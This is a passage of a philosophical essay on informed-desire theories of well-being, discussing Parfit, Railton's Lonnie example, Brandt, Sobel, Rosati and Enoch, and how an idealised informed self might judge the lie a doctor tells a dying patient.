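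Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, gives an example of how counting satisfied desires can go wrong. He offers to make your life better by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will wake each morning for the rest of your life with a very strong desire for another injection, and he will give you enough of the drug to satisfy it at once. Neither the craving nor the injection is pleasant or painful. You would rather not be an addict, but thousands of strong, satisfied desires outweigh this one objection, so counting desires implies that he has made your life better.

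Adding up can also favour a very long, dull life over a short and splendid one. Fifty excellent years worth 100 units each come to 5,000, and a life worth one unit a year exceeds that total after 5,000 years. Similarly, a huge population with lives barely worth living can have a greater total than a smaller, happier one. Parfit denies that the long, dull life is better. He thinks we should appeal only to "global" preferences, which are about a whole life or a substantial part of one, such as the addict's preference not to be addicted.

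The father's global preference, however, is to die for his sons. A theory that relies on global preferences therefore handles the addict but brings back Overvold's problem, while one that counts desires avoids Overvold's problem but fails to handle the addict. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, points this out and also describes a sacrifice that counting future desires can't explain. You and a friend both crave the last slice of pizza, and you say you are full so that your friend will eat it. You crave the slice all evening but never wish you had taken it. Unlike the father, you have not given up a long future, and you got the outcome you preferred throughout. Yet you seem to have acted against your own interests.

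Heathwood responds by separating two senses of "want". In one sense, people want whatever they voluntarily choose. In the other, they want only what attracts or excites them. You chose to let your friend have the slice, but only the thought of eating it yourself appealed to you. If welfare depends on getting what attracts us, you made a small sacrifice. Heathwood believes the distinction also deals with the case of Parfit's addict.

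If Heathwood is right, the two rules can give different verdicts about the pizza. Suppose your friend sees through the lie and insists that you eat the slice. Your welfare goes up because you get what attracted you, but you still think your friend should have had it. The endorsement rule would count your objection, since judging an action is more like choosing than craving. A utilitarian who adopted his theory would count it only as far as you found the thought of eating the slice unattractive or felt guilty afterwards.

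### Wishes about distant things

Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has what doctors believe is a fatal disease. He feels sorry for the stranger and strongly wants him to be cured. They never meet again, and Parfit never learns that the stranger later recovers. If satisfying any of a person's desires makes their life go better, then the recovery is good for Parfit, which he finds implausible.

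His alternative, the Success Theory, counts only desires about one's own life. It is not always obvious which desires this excludes. Suppose Parfit is in exile and can't communicate with his children. If an avalanche kills one of them, this is not bad for him on this theory, however much he wanted the child to live. But if his children's lives go wrong because of mistakes he made in bringing them up, he has failed at something he tried to do, and his own life is worse for it, even if he never finds out or it happens after his death. The Success Theory would also count the dying patient's wish not to be deceived, but probably not her wish to save a distant rain forest.

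Heathwood thinks this restriction leaves out too much. If someone's greatest wish tonight is for her team to win, and it does, then surely something has gone well for her, though the match was not about her life. But she will presumably watch the match or hear the score, while Parfit never learns what happened to the stranger.

Tomasik is more willing to count wishes when the person will never know what happened. Suppose a friend leaves you alone with her diary, which is marked private. Reading it would go against her wishes even if she never found out and nothing else followed. He also considers a dying grandfather who tells only you that he wants his fortune to go to his favourite grandson. If you keep quiet, you will get some of the money and can give it to charity. Tomasik isn't certain, but he leans towards thinking that it matters whether the wish comes true, as well as whether the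 grandfather believed it would.

Under the endorsement rule, we can count Parfit's hope without claiming that the stranger's recovery is good for Parfit. But we must decide whether the cure affects him, and neither way of deciding is attractive. If an action affects only those whose welfare it changes, we need a theory of welfare to tell whose verdicts count, and the endorsement rule no longer avoids the dispute about what is good for people. If an action affects everyone who has a wish about it, the stranger's doctor should consult Parfit too, and two people deciding whether to live together should consult a neighbour who disapproves.

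Some distant wishes seem to have no point. Carlsmith imagines a man who wants there to be an even number of tennis balls in a particular faraway box that he will never see. Adding a ball would give the man no pleasure, but Carlsmith says he would happily add one, and not merely because it would take little effort. When he pictures the man hoping and weeping over the box, he sympathises with him and wants to help. He is less sure that he would give up as much for this as he would to help someone flourish in a more conventional way.

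Parfit discusses a similar character, borrowed from John Rawls, who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. In Parfit's version, the man knows he could make great and useful advances in mathematics but would still rather count grass. Parfit takes this as evidence against desire-based theories of welfare. An objective-list theorist can say the man would be better off doing mathematics. Under the endorsement rule, his own view counts in favour of leaving him alone, though the people who would have used his results might disagree.

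### Carlsmith's dilemma

Carlsmith concludes that anyone who wants to help others impartially must choose between two unattractive options. They can promote a particular idea of what is good for people, which sometimes means imposing it on those who would rather have something else. Or they can satisfy people's informed preferences, whatever these are.

The second option passes the golden-rule test with a single recipient, but it may demand a great deal from everyone else. Suppose many paperclip-lovers live in distant star systems and will never meet us or learn what we do. If there are enough of them, the best way to satisfy preferences overall may be to build paperclip factories instead of saving lives. Carlsmith also imagines a machine that keeps producing AI systems with randomly chosen goals, while he works himself to exhaustion rearranging his part of the universe to suit them. He expects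 he would eventually ask himself why he was doing it. Malicious preferences and the preferences of people who might never exist make the problem worse.

He can't easily avoid the problem by ignoring the paperclip-lovers. He finds it natural to help a version of Clippy that consciously hopes for more paperclips, and much less natural to help an unconscious factory that produces them. But if preferences matter because they are preferences, it is unclear why feelings should make the difference. And if he excludes some preferences because he finds them pointless or cruel, he is again imposing his own values.

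Carlsmith tentatively chooses the first option. He thinks we should accept that we hope other people will live certain kinds of lives, and that even an ideally informed recipient might not share this hope. He doesn't think this entitles anyone to force unwanted benefits on people. A helper with joy and knowledge to offer can look for people who want them, as Johnny Appleseed could look for farmers who like apples. Such people are common today, since most people want others to save lives and cure diseases. Carlsmith would also lean heavily towards helping people on their own terms, especially those we already share the world with, so Billy should usually get his Xbox. People with very different values also have reasons to trade, keep agreements and live in peace, and for these purposes what others want matters whether or not we admire it.

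He admits this is less impartial than he had hoped. Someone who wants nothing the helper values will tend to get less help.

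## Building the well-informed judge

A patient's informed self is hypothetical, so nobody can ask her what she thinks. A theory that relies on her opinion has to describe her well enough for other people to work out what it would be. It has to specify which facts she knows, how vividly she grasps them, which errors of reasoning she avoids, which of the patient's desires and traits she keeps, and what question she is asked. Philosophers have mostly developed such accounts to explain what is good for a person, so anyone who wants an informed self to judge how other people treat the patient will need to add to them.

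### Lonnie and the milk

A much-discussed example comes from *Moral Realism*, a 1986 article by the philosopher Peter Railton. Lonnie is travelling abroad and feels miserable. He wants to settle his stomach and craves a familiar drink, milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated, and milk is hard to digest, so drinking it would make him worse.

Railton calls the actual person A and the informed version A+. A+ has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and complete knowledge of the laws of nature and of his own body, mind, history and surroundings. He also never fails to choose effective means to his ends. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were in A's actual condition and circumstances.

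Lonnie-Plus knows that drinking plenty of clear liquids would soon make Lonnie feel better and would even ease his homesickness. He also knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find them, and what will happen if Lonnie stays dehydrated. Knowing all this, he would want to want clear liquids if he were in Lonnie's place. Clear liquids are therefore good for Lonnie, even though he craves milk.

Railton thinks the facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and situation make the liquids good for Lonnie and also explain Lonnie-Plus's wish. The wish itself doesn't make them good for him. Railton compares this to radioactive decay. If a sample of uranium has a one in five chance of decaying at a certain rate, an ideally informed person will estimate the chance at one in five, but the estimate doesn't make it so.

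*Ideal Decisions* (2005), a blog post about Railton's theory, takes a similar view. If my idealised self chooses something because it is good for me, then my real reason for pursuing it is whatever persuaded him, which may simply be that it would satisfy my desires. This is awkward for the endorsement rule, because if my idealised self is only a way of finding out what is good for me, a utilitarian who already knew the facts would not need him. A defender could reply that approval matters in itself, at least when the question is how one person may treat another.

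People sometimes discover by trial and error what an informed self would have told them. In Railton's story, Lonnie drinks the milk, feels worse, and then buys some 7-Up because he recognises the sign in a shop window. He recovers, and after a few more trips he comes to want clear drinks whenever he feels this way. Railton expects people to be better judges of their own interests than outsiders are, especially as they gain experience. But he also thinks someone can easily go through a normal life without noticing some of her most basic interests.

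### Which facts, and how vividly

Sidgwick described an informed desirer in *Methods of Ethics* (1907), long before Railton did. John Rawls gave a related account, which he called "deliberative rationality", in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and Richard Brandt gave another in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). In a 1952 article, Roderick Firth proposed an "ideal observer" to explain what moral judgements mean, rather than what is good for a particular person.

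| | Facts added | How the judge takes them in | What the judge decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sidgwick | All the consequences of each course of action | Foresees them and feels them in imagination | What she would now desire on the whole |
| Rawls | All the relevant facts about each plan of life | Reflects on what carrying out each plan would be like | Which plan best fulfils her more fundamental desires |
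| Brandt | The available information that bears on a desire | Goes over it repeatedly and vividly | Nothing directly; the test is whether the desire survives |
| Railton | Everything about herself and her circumstances | Knows it completely and vividly | What she would want her actual self to want |
| Firth | All the non-moral facts | Imagines them all vividly | How to react to an act, as an impartial observer |

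Sidgwick explains why an informed desirer needs more than facts. A man may drink champagne that he knows will disagree with him, because he foresees the after-effects without feeling them in advance. An informed desirer therefore needs a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual". She must also suppose that she could get what she is judging, because sensible people suppress their desires for perfect health or great wealth when these are out of reach, but don't think such health or wealth any less good.

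Sidgwick's informed desirer judges at the time of choice, because some actions lower a person's standards. Someone who ends up living like a "contented pig" may never regret it, but Sidgwick doesn't think this proves the choice was good. He called this account only admissible, and preferred to define a person's good as what she would desire if her desires were in harmony with reason and only her own existence counted. This second definition requires her desires to meet a standard of reason, while the first relies only on facts about what she would want.

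Brandt's informed person knows less than Railton's. Suppose the dying patient's brother died alone last night and nobody has found him. Railton's A+ knows that the patient can no longer reconcile with him, so she may no longer mind the doctor's lie. The patient would still want the truth under Brandt's account, because nobody could have told her about her brother. The doctor can't act on facts that nobody has, so Brandt's version is more useful for guiding decisions. But the brother's death seems relevant to whether the truth helped her.

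Rawls recognised that real people can't review every plan of life. He thought they should deliberate only as long as finding a better plan would be worth the effort, and that someone who had done this had no reason to blame herself if things went badly.

Full information might have to include experience as well as facts. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, points out that you can know everything about two films except how each would affect you, which only someone who had watched both could know. To choose between careers or religions, the informed self would need to have experienced whole lives. Sobel and Rosati (1995, *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*) both doubt that anyone could compare so many lives from the inside.

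### Which desires survive

Brandt's procedure, which he called "cognitive psychotherapy", consists of repeatedly confronting a desire with relevant information, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. According to Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Brandt excluded the influence of anyone's prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced states such as relaxation. He wanted only facts and logic to change the desire, not other people's values.

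A typical target would be a fear of all dogs that began with one bite in childhood. Repeatedly picturing how harmless most dogs are might weaken it. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* describes the procedure as a way of undoing such associations, but objects that it separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, rather than rational from irrational ones.

Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive the procedure. He accepts that some desires learned very early would survive anything, and so would be rational. Sennett thinks this is a serious mistake. His example is an alcoholic who can't stop drinking even after losing his family, his job and his friends. If no amount of vivid reflection would remove the craving, it is rational on Brandt's definition. Sennett suggests calling a desire rational only if reflecting on the facts would create or strengthen it, and "non-rational"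 if reflection would leave it unchanged.

If the alcoholic's informed self still has the craving, he may approve of a friend who brings him a bottle. He presumably also still wants his family back, so his verdict will depend on which desire is stronger. If the craving is stronger, the endorsement rule gives no grounds for ignoring it unless the rule also corrects desires that don't respond to facts.

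Railton corrects even less than Brandt does. A+ chooses means well, but the procedure doesn't rule out cruel or tasteless ends. Railton would rather call such ends morally or aesthetically bad than deny that they could be part of what is good for someone. He says some people might be made so that they need unappealing things to flourish. An informed self built this way can therefore approve of cruelty if the actual person is cruel enough.

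Learning a fact can also change what a person wants for its own sake. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith imagines Alfred, who wants his new puppy Doggo to be happy. Doggo is a robot with no consciousness, and if Alfred learned this, he would stop caring about its happiness.

*Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), another blog post, includes a debate about which changes of this kind to allow. One commenter would accept any new desire that naturally results from learning the facts. The post's author wants the change to be rational as well. He imagines that, because of some quirk of human psychology, learning everything about snails would make us want to count blades of grass. This seems like a fault in our psychology, and it wouldn't give us a reason to start counting. The commenter replies that informed people would know where the desire came from, and might well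 want to resist it. An endorsement rule has to specify which new desires count, because they may be what leads an informed person to object to an act.

### One judge for everyone

Firth uses one kind of judge, the ideal observer, for every moral question. On his theory, to call an act wrong is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, imagines them vividly, is consistent, and has no personal interests or attachments that favour anyone. He is otherwise a normal person. Firth left out moral knowledge because an observer who already knew which acts were wrong couldn't be used to define wrongness.

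An ideal observer of the doctor's choice would know that the patient wants to see her brother again, but only her informed self would share the wish. Firth makes each judge impartial, whereas the endorsement rule lets the judges stay partial and relies on how their verdicts are combined to treat people fairly. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues that Firth's theory can explain real moral disagreement. On that theory, two people who argue about the lie disagree about how the same kind of observer would react. But if the patient's informed self rejects the lie and her husband's accepts it, the two may simply want different things.

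Firth didn't say that an ideal observer would maximise welfare. Adding equal concern for everyone brings the account closer to utilitarianism. Sidgwick included such concern when he defined what is good, without reference to any particular person, as what a rational being would desire if he cared equally about all existence.

Railton starts from A+ and reaches a similar view. He suggests that the right act is the one it would be rational to approve of, given full and vivid information, if the interests of everyone affected counted equally. He describes this theory as consequentialist, aggregative and maximising. It differs from classical utilitarianism because it doesn't assume that people's interests all reduce to one good, such as happiness. Consulting informed selves is therefore compatible with something very close to utilitarianism, provided they are consulted only about what is good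 for each person.

### Examples and advice

The simplest way to use an informed self is to copy what she would want for herself, which philosophers call the example model. It fails in the doctor's case. The patient wants to know what the scan showed, but her informed self already knows and has no wish to find out, so on this model the patient would gain nothing by being told. For the same reason, the model implies that no one would benefit from a map or a lesson. Railton noticed this problem, so he didn't ask what A+ wants for himself.

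The informed self may also have acquired tastes that are no use to the actual person. Shemmer describes a labourer with little education whose informed self has studied mathematics and loves proving theorems. The informed self would happily spend the day on a difficult proof, but this doesn't make it a good way for the labourer to spend the day.

Railton's question to A+ is a version of the advice model, in which the informed self says what she wants for the actual person in that person's situation. The patient's informed self can say, "If I were in her position, I would want the doctor to tell me," and the mathematician can recommend an evening class or a day off.

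The example model contains an error that Robert Shope, in 1978, called the conditional fallacy. People commit it when they define something by what would happen under some condition, but overlook that the condition would change it. Suppose someone defines a dark room as one in which a visitor who switched on the light would see nothing. Switching on the light makes the room bright, so no room with a working light would count as dark. In the same way, informing the patient removes the ignorance that gave her a reason to ask about the scan.

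The advice model can run into the same trouble. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* describes a man whose strongest desire is never to become stupider than he used to be, and who would rather die if he did. He is as clever as ever. His informed self keeps the desire, since he is still choosing means to the same ends. But the informed self is far cleverer than the actual man, so for him, being in the actual man's condition would be a terrible decline. Asked what he would want in that condition, he says he would want to die. The advice model then implies that death is good for a man in perfect mental health.

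The post credits Liz Harman with a way to avoid this by fixing what the desire refers to before informing him. "Never stupider than I used to be" would then mean never stupider than the actual man, so his ordinary abilities would count as acceptable. The post favors changing the question instead. The informed self supposes that he has always been in the actual man's condition, rather than imagining that he has lost his powers, and asks what he wants on that basis. He might decide to take a logic course to keep his mind sharp, even though he already knows all of logic.

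A commenter objects that this requires the informed self to use knowledge while supposing that he lacks it. The author replies that children do something similar when they pretend to be someone else. The informed self can reason from the facts as long as he doesn't treat them as things he would know in the other man's position. This seems workable, and the patient's informed self has to do much the same to see why the patient should ask about the scan.

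*Ideal Decisions* offers another version of the advice model, in which A becomes A+, makes his choice, and then turns back into A. This gives A+ a selfish reason to look after A. But a commenter points out that A+ may despise the person he is about to become, as a meat-eater might if he suddenly felt full empathy for the animals he eats. This version also makes the case of the man who fears decline worse, because turning back would be a real decline.

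### Shemmer's four readings

Shemmer argues that the advice model leaves out the standard by which an informed self decides what to advise. Suppose John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. His wanting this doesn't show that it is good for the neighbour. Similarly, if an informed self wants an easy life for himself and a hard one for the actual person, his wishes don't show what is good for that person. Requiring him to be benevolent doesn't help to define welfare, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone.

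Shemmer therefore looks for a reading of Railton on which the advice is reasonable, has definite content, and is something the actual person could in principle accept.

He begins with the literal reading, on which something is good for you if your informed self, contemplating your situation, would want you to want it. Suppose you are about to drink what you think is gin but is really bitter lemonade, which you dislike. Your informed self is supposed to want you to lose the desire to drink it. But unless you learned something new, you would have to lose that desire suddenly and for no reason. It would be unreasonable to want that for you except in an emergency, so your informed self would mostly have to leave your desires as they are.

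Perhaps your informed self should imagine that you have all his information. This would explain why your desire changed, but it would also turn you into him, so the advice model would become the example model.

On another reading, he imagines only that you have learned what he wants you to want. This explains the change without making you omniscient, but he still has no standard for choosing what to want for you.

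The reading that Shemmer keeps adds such a standard. Your informed self may want you to have a desire only if it would be rational for you to adopt that desire on learning that he wants you to have it. This requires a justification that you, or someone you could reasonably trust, could understand. If the glass contains petrol instead of gin, the requirement is easily met, because someone could test the liquid and you don't want to die.

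Matters of taste are harder. Shemmer imagines that you are in the mood for an action film and go to see the latest Bond. It is a good action film, but you hate it and wish you were watching something subtler. If you had wanted to see a drama instead, you would have had a wonderful time. Most people would say the drama would have been better for you. But Shemmer's reading can't support that judgment, because no evidence available beforehand could have shown that your informed self had good grounds for preferring the drama. He concludes that we must either stop defining welfare by informed desires, or accept that it depends on what we already want together with publicly available information.

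This seems too strict. If a friend's last ten recommendations suited you, you have a good reason to trust the eleventh, even if you can't explain why you will like the film. Shemmer would answer that this assumes you want whatever you will enjoy, and that a desire-based theory was supposed to explain enjoyment in terms of desire. But someone who only wants to know whether you would approve of being taken to the drama doesn't need to define enjoyment.

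Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, uses the example of David, a lonely traveller, to raise a related difficulty. David is about to turn on the radio, which has only boring news, and doesn't know about a music festival near his apartment. If only David's informed self can tell whether music is good for him, then what is good for David seems to depend on what he thinks is good, which is circular. Outsiders might judge by whether he already likes music, but some people discover music late. Or they might say that he would become a fan if he had full information, but Zhuang asks why that matters to the present David, who may feel nothing for music.

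### From advice to approval

Under the endorsement rule, A+ judges whether to approve of what someone else does to A, rather than what A should want. This removes the problem with the bitter lemonade, because a friend can take the glass away without anyone having to wish for a sudden change in your desires. Where Shemmer's requirement still applies, it limits the friend, who must be able to justify the act to you or to someone you could trust.

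To rate an act, an informed self needs to know more about the person who does it. Suppose Maria, another guest at the hotel, realises that Lonnie is dehydrated. She could tell him and offer him water, or she could pour away the milk, say the shop has run out, and leave him with only water to drink. Either way, he drinks the same amount of water and recovers equally well, and he never learns of the lie. If welfare is happiness, a utilitarian would rate the two acts equally unless the lie has some further effect. Lonnie-Plus may well approve only of the honest one. To decide, he needs to know what Maria said, why she said it, and whether she could have persuaded Lonnie honestly.

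Like the dying patient's informed self, he knows about the lie when he judges it, but he has to judge how badly Lonnie needs water by Lonnie's condition. So the question for him is roughly whether, knowing all that he knows, he approves of Maria's treating Lonnie this way, given the state Lonnie is in. It is harder to settle whether he should also know how the act turned out, because a lucky result might make him too forgiving.

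Lonnie's informed self also needs to know how the act would harm other people. Another of Railton's travellers, Tad, is in the same state as Lonnie. Suppose Maria can help Lonnie only by taking Tad's water. An informed self who cared only about Lonnie's health would approve. Sidgwick deliberately set aside a person's benevolent desires for others, which makes sense when defining that person's own good. But if the endorsement rule left them out, it would ignore part of what Lonnie thinks about the theft.

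Including them makes the verdicts harder to add up. Suppose Lonnie gains 5 units of welfare from the water and Tad loses 4. The total is +1, so a utilitarian who ignores side effects would have Maria take it. Adding the informed selves' verdicts gives the same answer if each rates only the effect on himself. But if Lonnie-Plus feels sorry for Tad and lowers his rating from +5 to +3, the total falls to −1, and Maria should leave the water where it is. As with Sally and Bob, a utilitarian can object that this counts Tad's loss twice. Having each person rate only his own treatment avoids the double counting, but then the endorsement rule no longer takes into account whether Lonnie approves of what Maria did.

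## Whether full information gives one verdict

Lonnie's informed self only has to know about milk, water and Maria to judge what Maria did. To judge a decision that changes someone's whole life, the informed self has to know what each possible life would be like to live. In the mid-1990s, David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued that nobody could know this about every life and still reach a single verdict that the actual person has reason to accept.

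### Living many lives

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the whole approach unworkable. He thinks some lives, like Shemmer's two films, can be judged only by experiencing them, so the informed self has to live them. But living one life can stop her from experiencing the next as she otherwise would. In Sobel's example, someone who remembers many first kisses can't find out what one would be like for a person who had never kissed anyone.

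If the informed self lives the lives one after another, her memories of earlier lives affect how she experiences each later one. She will experience the tenth life remembering nine others, although the actual person would live only that one.

She might instead forget each life before starting the next, and get all her memories back at the end. Each life would then feel as it should while she was living it, but she could compare them only afterwards, from memory. If she suddenly recalled a quiet village life along with a hundred livelier ones, she might no longer feel what had made the village life satisfying. Sobel also thinks the process might drive her mad. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but perhaps nobody enough like the actual person would stay sane.

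The dying patient's case raises the same difficulty. If the doctor lies, the patient enjoys the next six months partly because she doesn't know about the cancer. Her informed self does know, so she can't experience those months as the patient would. If she forgot the diagnosis, lived the six months and then remembered it, she would look back on her retirement plans knowing they had been pointless, and might reject the lie for that reason. But the actual patient never looks back, so it's unclear whether the informed self has learned something about those months or whether her knowledge has only spoiled them for her.

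Sobel has two more objections. A person's outlook changes with age, so informing her at thirty and at sixty could produce two informed selves who disagree. Choosing one of them looks arbitrary, and combining them requires some way to trade one off against the other. The informed self might also get so used to her extraordinary knowledge that an ordinary life would seem worse than death to her, as life with severe brain damage does to many people. She could reach this conclusion without any unusual desire, unlike the man who would rather die than become stupider.

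Someone could deny that judging a life requires having experienced it. The informed self might know how content she would be in the village, and for how long, without having felt that contentment. This seems plausible if she only has to estimate how much she would enjoy each life, but less so if she has to say which life she prefers, since people's preferences often depend on how things feel.

### Two careers in two orders

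*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes a philosopher who has to choose between a teaching job at Oxford and a career as a folk fiddler in Sweden. She will come to prefer whichever life she chooses, so her later preferences won't help her decide.

An informed self was supposed to help by judging both careers from a position outside either. Suppose the philosopher's informed self lives through both in her imagination, accurately and in full, and rates each out of ten. With invented numbers, the ratings might depend on the order:

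| Order of learning | Rating of Oxford | Rating of Sweden | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, then Sweden | 8 | 5 | Oxford |
| Sweden, then Oxford | 7 | 8 | Sweden |

If she spends twenty years in seminars first, she comes to want an argument in everything, and fiddle tunes soon bore her. If she spends twenty years playing for dancers first, she comes to love making something with other people, and philosophy seems lonely, though she still enjoys it. She learns the same facts in both orders and makes no mistakes. Suppose a friend can recommend her for only one of the jobs and wants to do what her informed self would approve of. Which job to recommend depends on the order, and the friend has no reason to prefer one order to the other.

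The friend could average the ratings, which gives 7.5 for Oxford and 6.5 for Sweden. But this assumes that an 8 from someone who has become a philosopher means the same as an 8 from someone who has become a fiddler. Rosati cites Allan Gibbard for the view that comparing the strength of preferences is as much a problem within one person's life as between people. If Gibbard is right, the average is as hard to justify as a sum of two people's ratings. There are also many orders to average over, since someone with ten possible lives could learn about them in 3,628,800 different orders.

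Order matters much less for small choices. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers cleanse the taster's palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and change the order. This works because one spoonful has no lasting effect on what she likes. Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's article, similarly argues that choosing liquorice ice cream over peach doesn't give anyone new tastes, but choosing a way of life does.

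Rosati thinks the order of learning is not the only problem. We imagine a "birds-eye point of view" from which a person could take in every standpoint she would have in her different lives. But to appreciate some lives fully, she must already be a certain sort of person. Norlin illustrates this with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Anyone who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no settled personality of her own, and so no basis for preferring either. Norlin replies that Rosati doesn't show such a person to be impossible, and can only insist that trying to imagine one leads to difficulties.

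### Whether the informed self speaks for her

Rosati also asks why an informed self's verdict should matter to the actual person, even if the informed self could reach a single one. She argues that what is good for someone must connect with what she cares about, and her informed self may care about different things. For example, suppose a woman with little empathy freely points out her friends' faults. Her informed self must feel what her friends feel to understand how much this hurts them, but the advice of someone with that much empathy may not move her. In Norlin's comparison, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her is obsessed with it.

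Murphy (1999) compares this with a familiar objection to John Rawls, who based principles of justice on what people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. Ronald Dworkin questioned whether an agreement between imaginary people could bind real ones. Murphy also quotes Sobel's similar worry that full information takes away the limitations that shape how people value things.

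The endorsement rule is especially vulnerable to Rosati's argument because it is supposed to give the people affected a say. Suppose the dying patient is angry with her husband and doesn't care how he will cope. Her informed self has experienced his grief as he does, and approves of the lie for his sake. If the patient found out, she could reasonably complain that the doctor had followed the wishes of someone kinder than her, and so had not given her a say.

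Rosati objected that full information accounts identify a person with her present motives, and so can't properly deal with the question of what kind of person to be. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies by counting a person's ideals among her motives. If the tactless woman already wishes she were more considerate, the judgments of her empathetic informed self reflect something she cares about. This reply works only for people who have such wishes, and the dying patient may be content to stay angry.

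Another reply is to reject Rosati's starting point, that nothing can be good for a person unless she is capable of caring about it. Sarch (2010) examines Rosati's five arguments for this view and concludes that they all fail. If Sarch is right, a utilitarian can promote things the patient could never care about. But the endorsement rule still has a problem, because its authority comes from the patient's approval, and she has little say if that approval is one she could never share.

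### Settling for less information

Norlin suggests that full information could mean everything the person herself is capable of knowing, instead of everything there is to know. He thinks Rosati might accept this, because she appeals to a person's judgement in "ordinary optimal conditions", when she is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. The dying patient can easily meet this standard. She needs to know about the scan, her brother and how her husband is likely to react, but she doesn't have to feel her husband's grief as he would.

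Fumagalli (2025) develops a position of this kind in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. He distinguishes three sorts of preference. Actual preferences are the ones people happen to have. Ideal preferences are the ones they would have with complete information and unlimited powers of thought. Informed preferences lie between the two, and are the ones people can form from accurate information and careful judgement about their options. Fumagalli rejects theories based on ideal preferences as untenable and defends those based on informed preferences.

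Informed preferences still have to meet standards of information and consistency. Consistency requires, for example, that someone who prefers Oxford to Sweden and Sweden to Paris also prefers Oxford to Paris. But Fumagalli lets people fall somewhat short of both standards, and thinks the amount of information they need can vary with the person and the choice. This helps him answer two objections. Critics such as Robert Sugden object that theories of this kind assume a perfectly rational agent inside each person, and that nobody can reconstruct what that agent would want. A theory that allows gaps in information and some inconsistency depends less on such an agent.

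A lower standard doesn't always produce a single answer. If the philosopher spent a month in Oxford and a month with a band in Sweden, the order of the visits might still affect the choice a little. Sugden also argues that people's informed choices can depend on the context in which they make them. Finally, someone has to decide how much information is enough, and that decision determines the verdict if the philosopher would choose Oxford after a month in each place but Sweden after a year in each.

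It may be better to accept that some questions have no answer. A theory of what is good for people needn't rank every pair of lives, just as a theory of baldness needn't set an exact number of hairs. If the philosopher's informed selves disagree about Oxford and Sweden, perhaps neither career is better for her. Her friend may recommend her for either job, but not for one that every informed self would reject. If the dying patient would object to the lie under every reasonable way of informing her, the doctor doesn't have to choose among those ways.

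Choosing arbitrarily when fully informed verdicts disagree is harder to accept if such disagreement is widespread. Tossing a coin is a sensible way to choose between two breakfast cereals, but few people would choose a career that way. Disagreement could be widespread because, although full information rules out options that people want only by mistake, it also adds options they have never heard of and would love if they tried them. Many of the lives still open to a person could then suit them about equally well.

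Other proposals give the disagreeing selves a vote, treat one of them as a trustee for the actual person, or let her choose which of them to trust. Letting her choose partly answers Rosati's complaint, since the informed self then has the actual person's authority. But the philosopher consults her informed selves because they know things she doesn't, and she would have to choose between them without that knowledge.

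### Why correct anyone?

If people's attitudes make things good for them, it is puzzling why anyone should consult attitudes those people don't have. David Enoch raised this problem in *Why Idealize?*, a 2005 article that Sobel answers in detail. Enoch compares desires to a watch. Someone who wants to know the time has a reason to check the battery, because the watch might be wrong. But if the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be no reason to check. Similarly, it makes sense to improve people's desires if those desires indicate what is good for them, but it isn't clear why one should if the desires make things good.

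Enoch thinks subjectivists face a dilemma. They have a natural reason to rely on people's actual desires, but then they get absurd results, such as that it is good to drink poison you believe is water. Relying on informed desires gives more sensible results, but the only good reason to do so assumes that the right answers already existed. He doesn't accept that sensible results are enough to justify using informed desires, since many theories could be made to fit them.

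The philosopher David Lewis suggested that the correction follows ordinary practice. When people aren't sure whether something would be good for them, they try to imagine it more fully, and trust the desire that results. Enoch answers that they do this because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that value doesn't depend on them. He concedes that his argument doesn't refute a subjectivist who openly proposes to revise the ordinary idea of value. Sobel points out that several of the best-known accounts, including Railton's and Brandt's, propose such a revision.

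Sobel's own answer is that a desire based on a mistake isn't really for the thing in question. A woman who longs to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible, wants the marriage she imagines, which differs from the real one. Full information gives her an accurate idea of the option, so her desire is for the option as it really is. As with the watch, she discovers something that was already true, but it is a fact about what the marriage would be like and not yet a fact about value.

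He also doubts that subjectivists required full information to get the answers they wanted. Critics often complain that nobody can tell what a fully informed person would want, which would make the requirement a poor way to get particular answers.

Enoch might say that informed desires are too remote from the actual person, but Sobel replies that people don't usually feel alienated from what they would want if they knew more. Visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and it would be odd for them to avoid asking because the answer might change what they wanted.

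Sobel's answer seems right for the endorsement rule. If the deceived patient thanks the doctor for the good news, she approves of an honest report that her scan was clear. She has given no verdict on the lie, because she doesn't know there was one. Asking her informed self replaces her verdict on an imaginary act with a verdict on the real one. Her informed self needs to know only what the doctor did and what it would mean for her, not everything.

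The answer helps less with whole lives. Sobel admits that this justification doesn't apply to an informed self who can't have an accurate idea of every option, and his own first-kiss argument suggests that nobody could have an accurate idea of them all. In 2009 he still thought informed-desire accounts were the most plausible theories of welfare available, but he didn't claim to have answered all the objections to them.

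### Keeping people's actual wishes

Murphy concludes instead that desire-based theories of welfare should drop hypothetical desires altogether, because the usual reasons for appealing to them aren't good enough. He allows that Sobel's and Rosati's objections are aimed at full information and that a more modest standard might avoid them.

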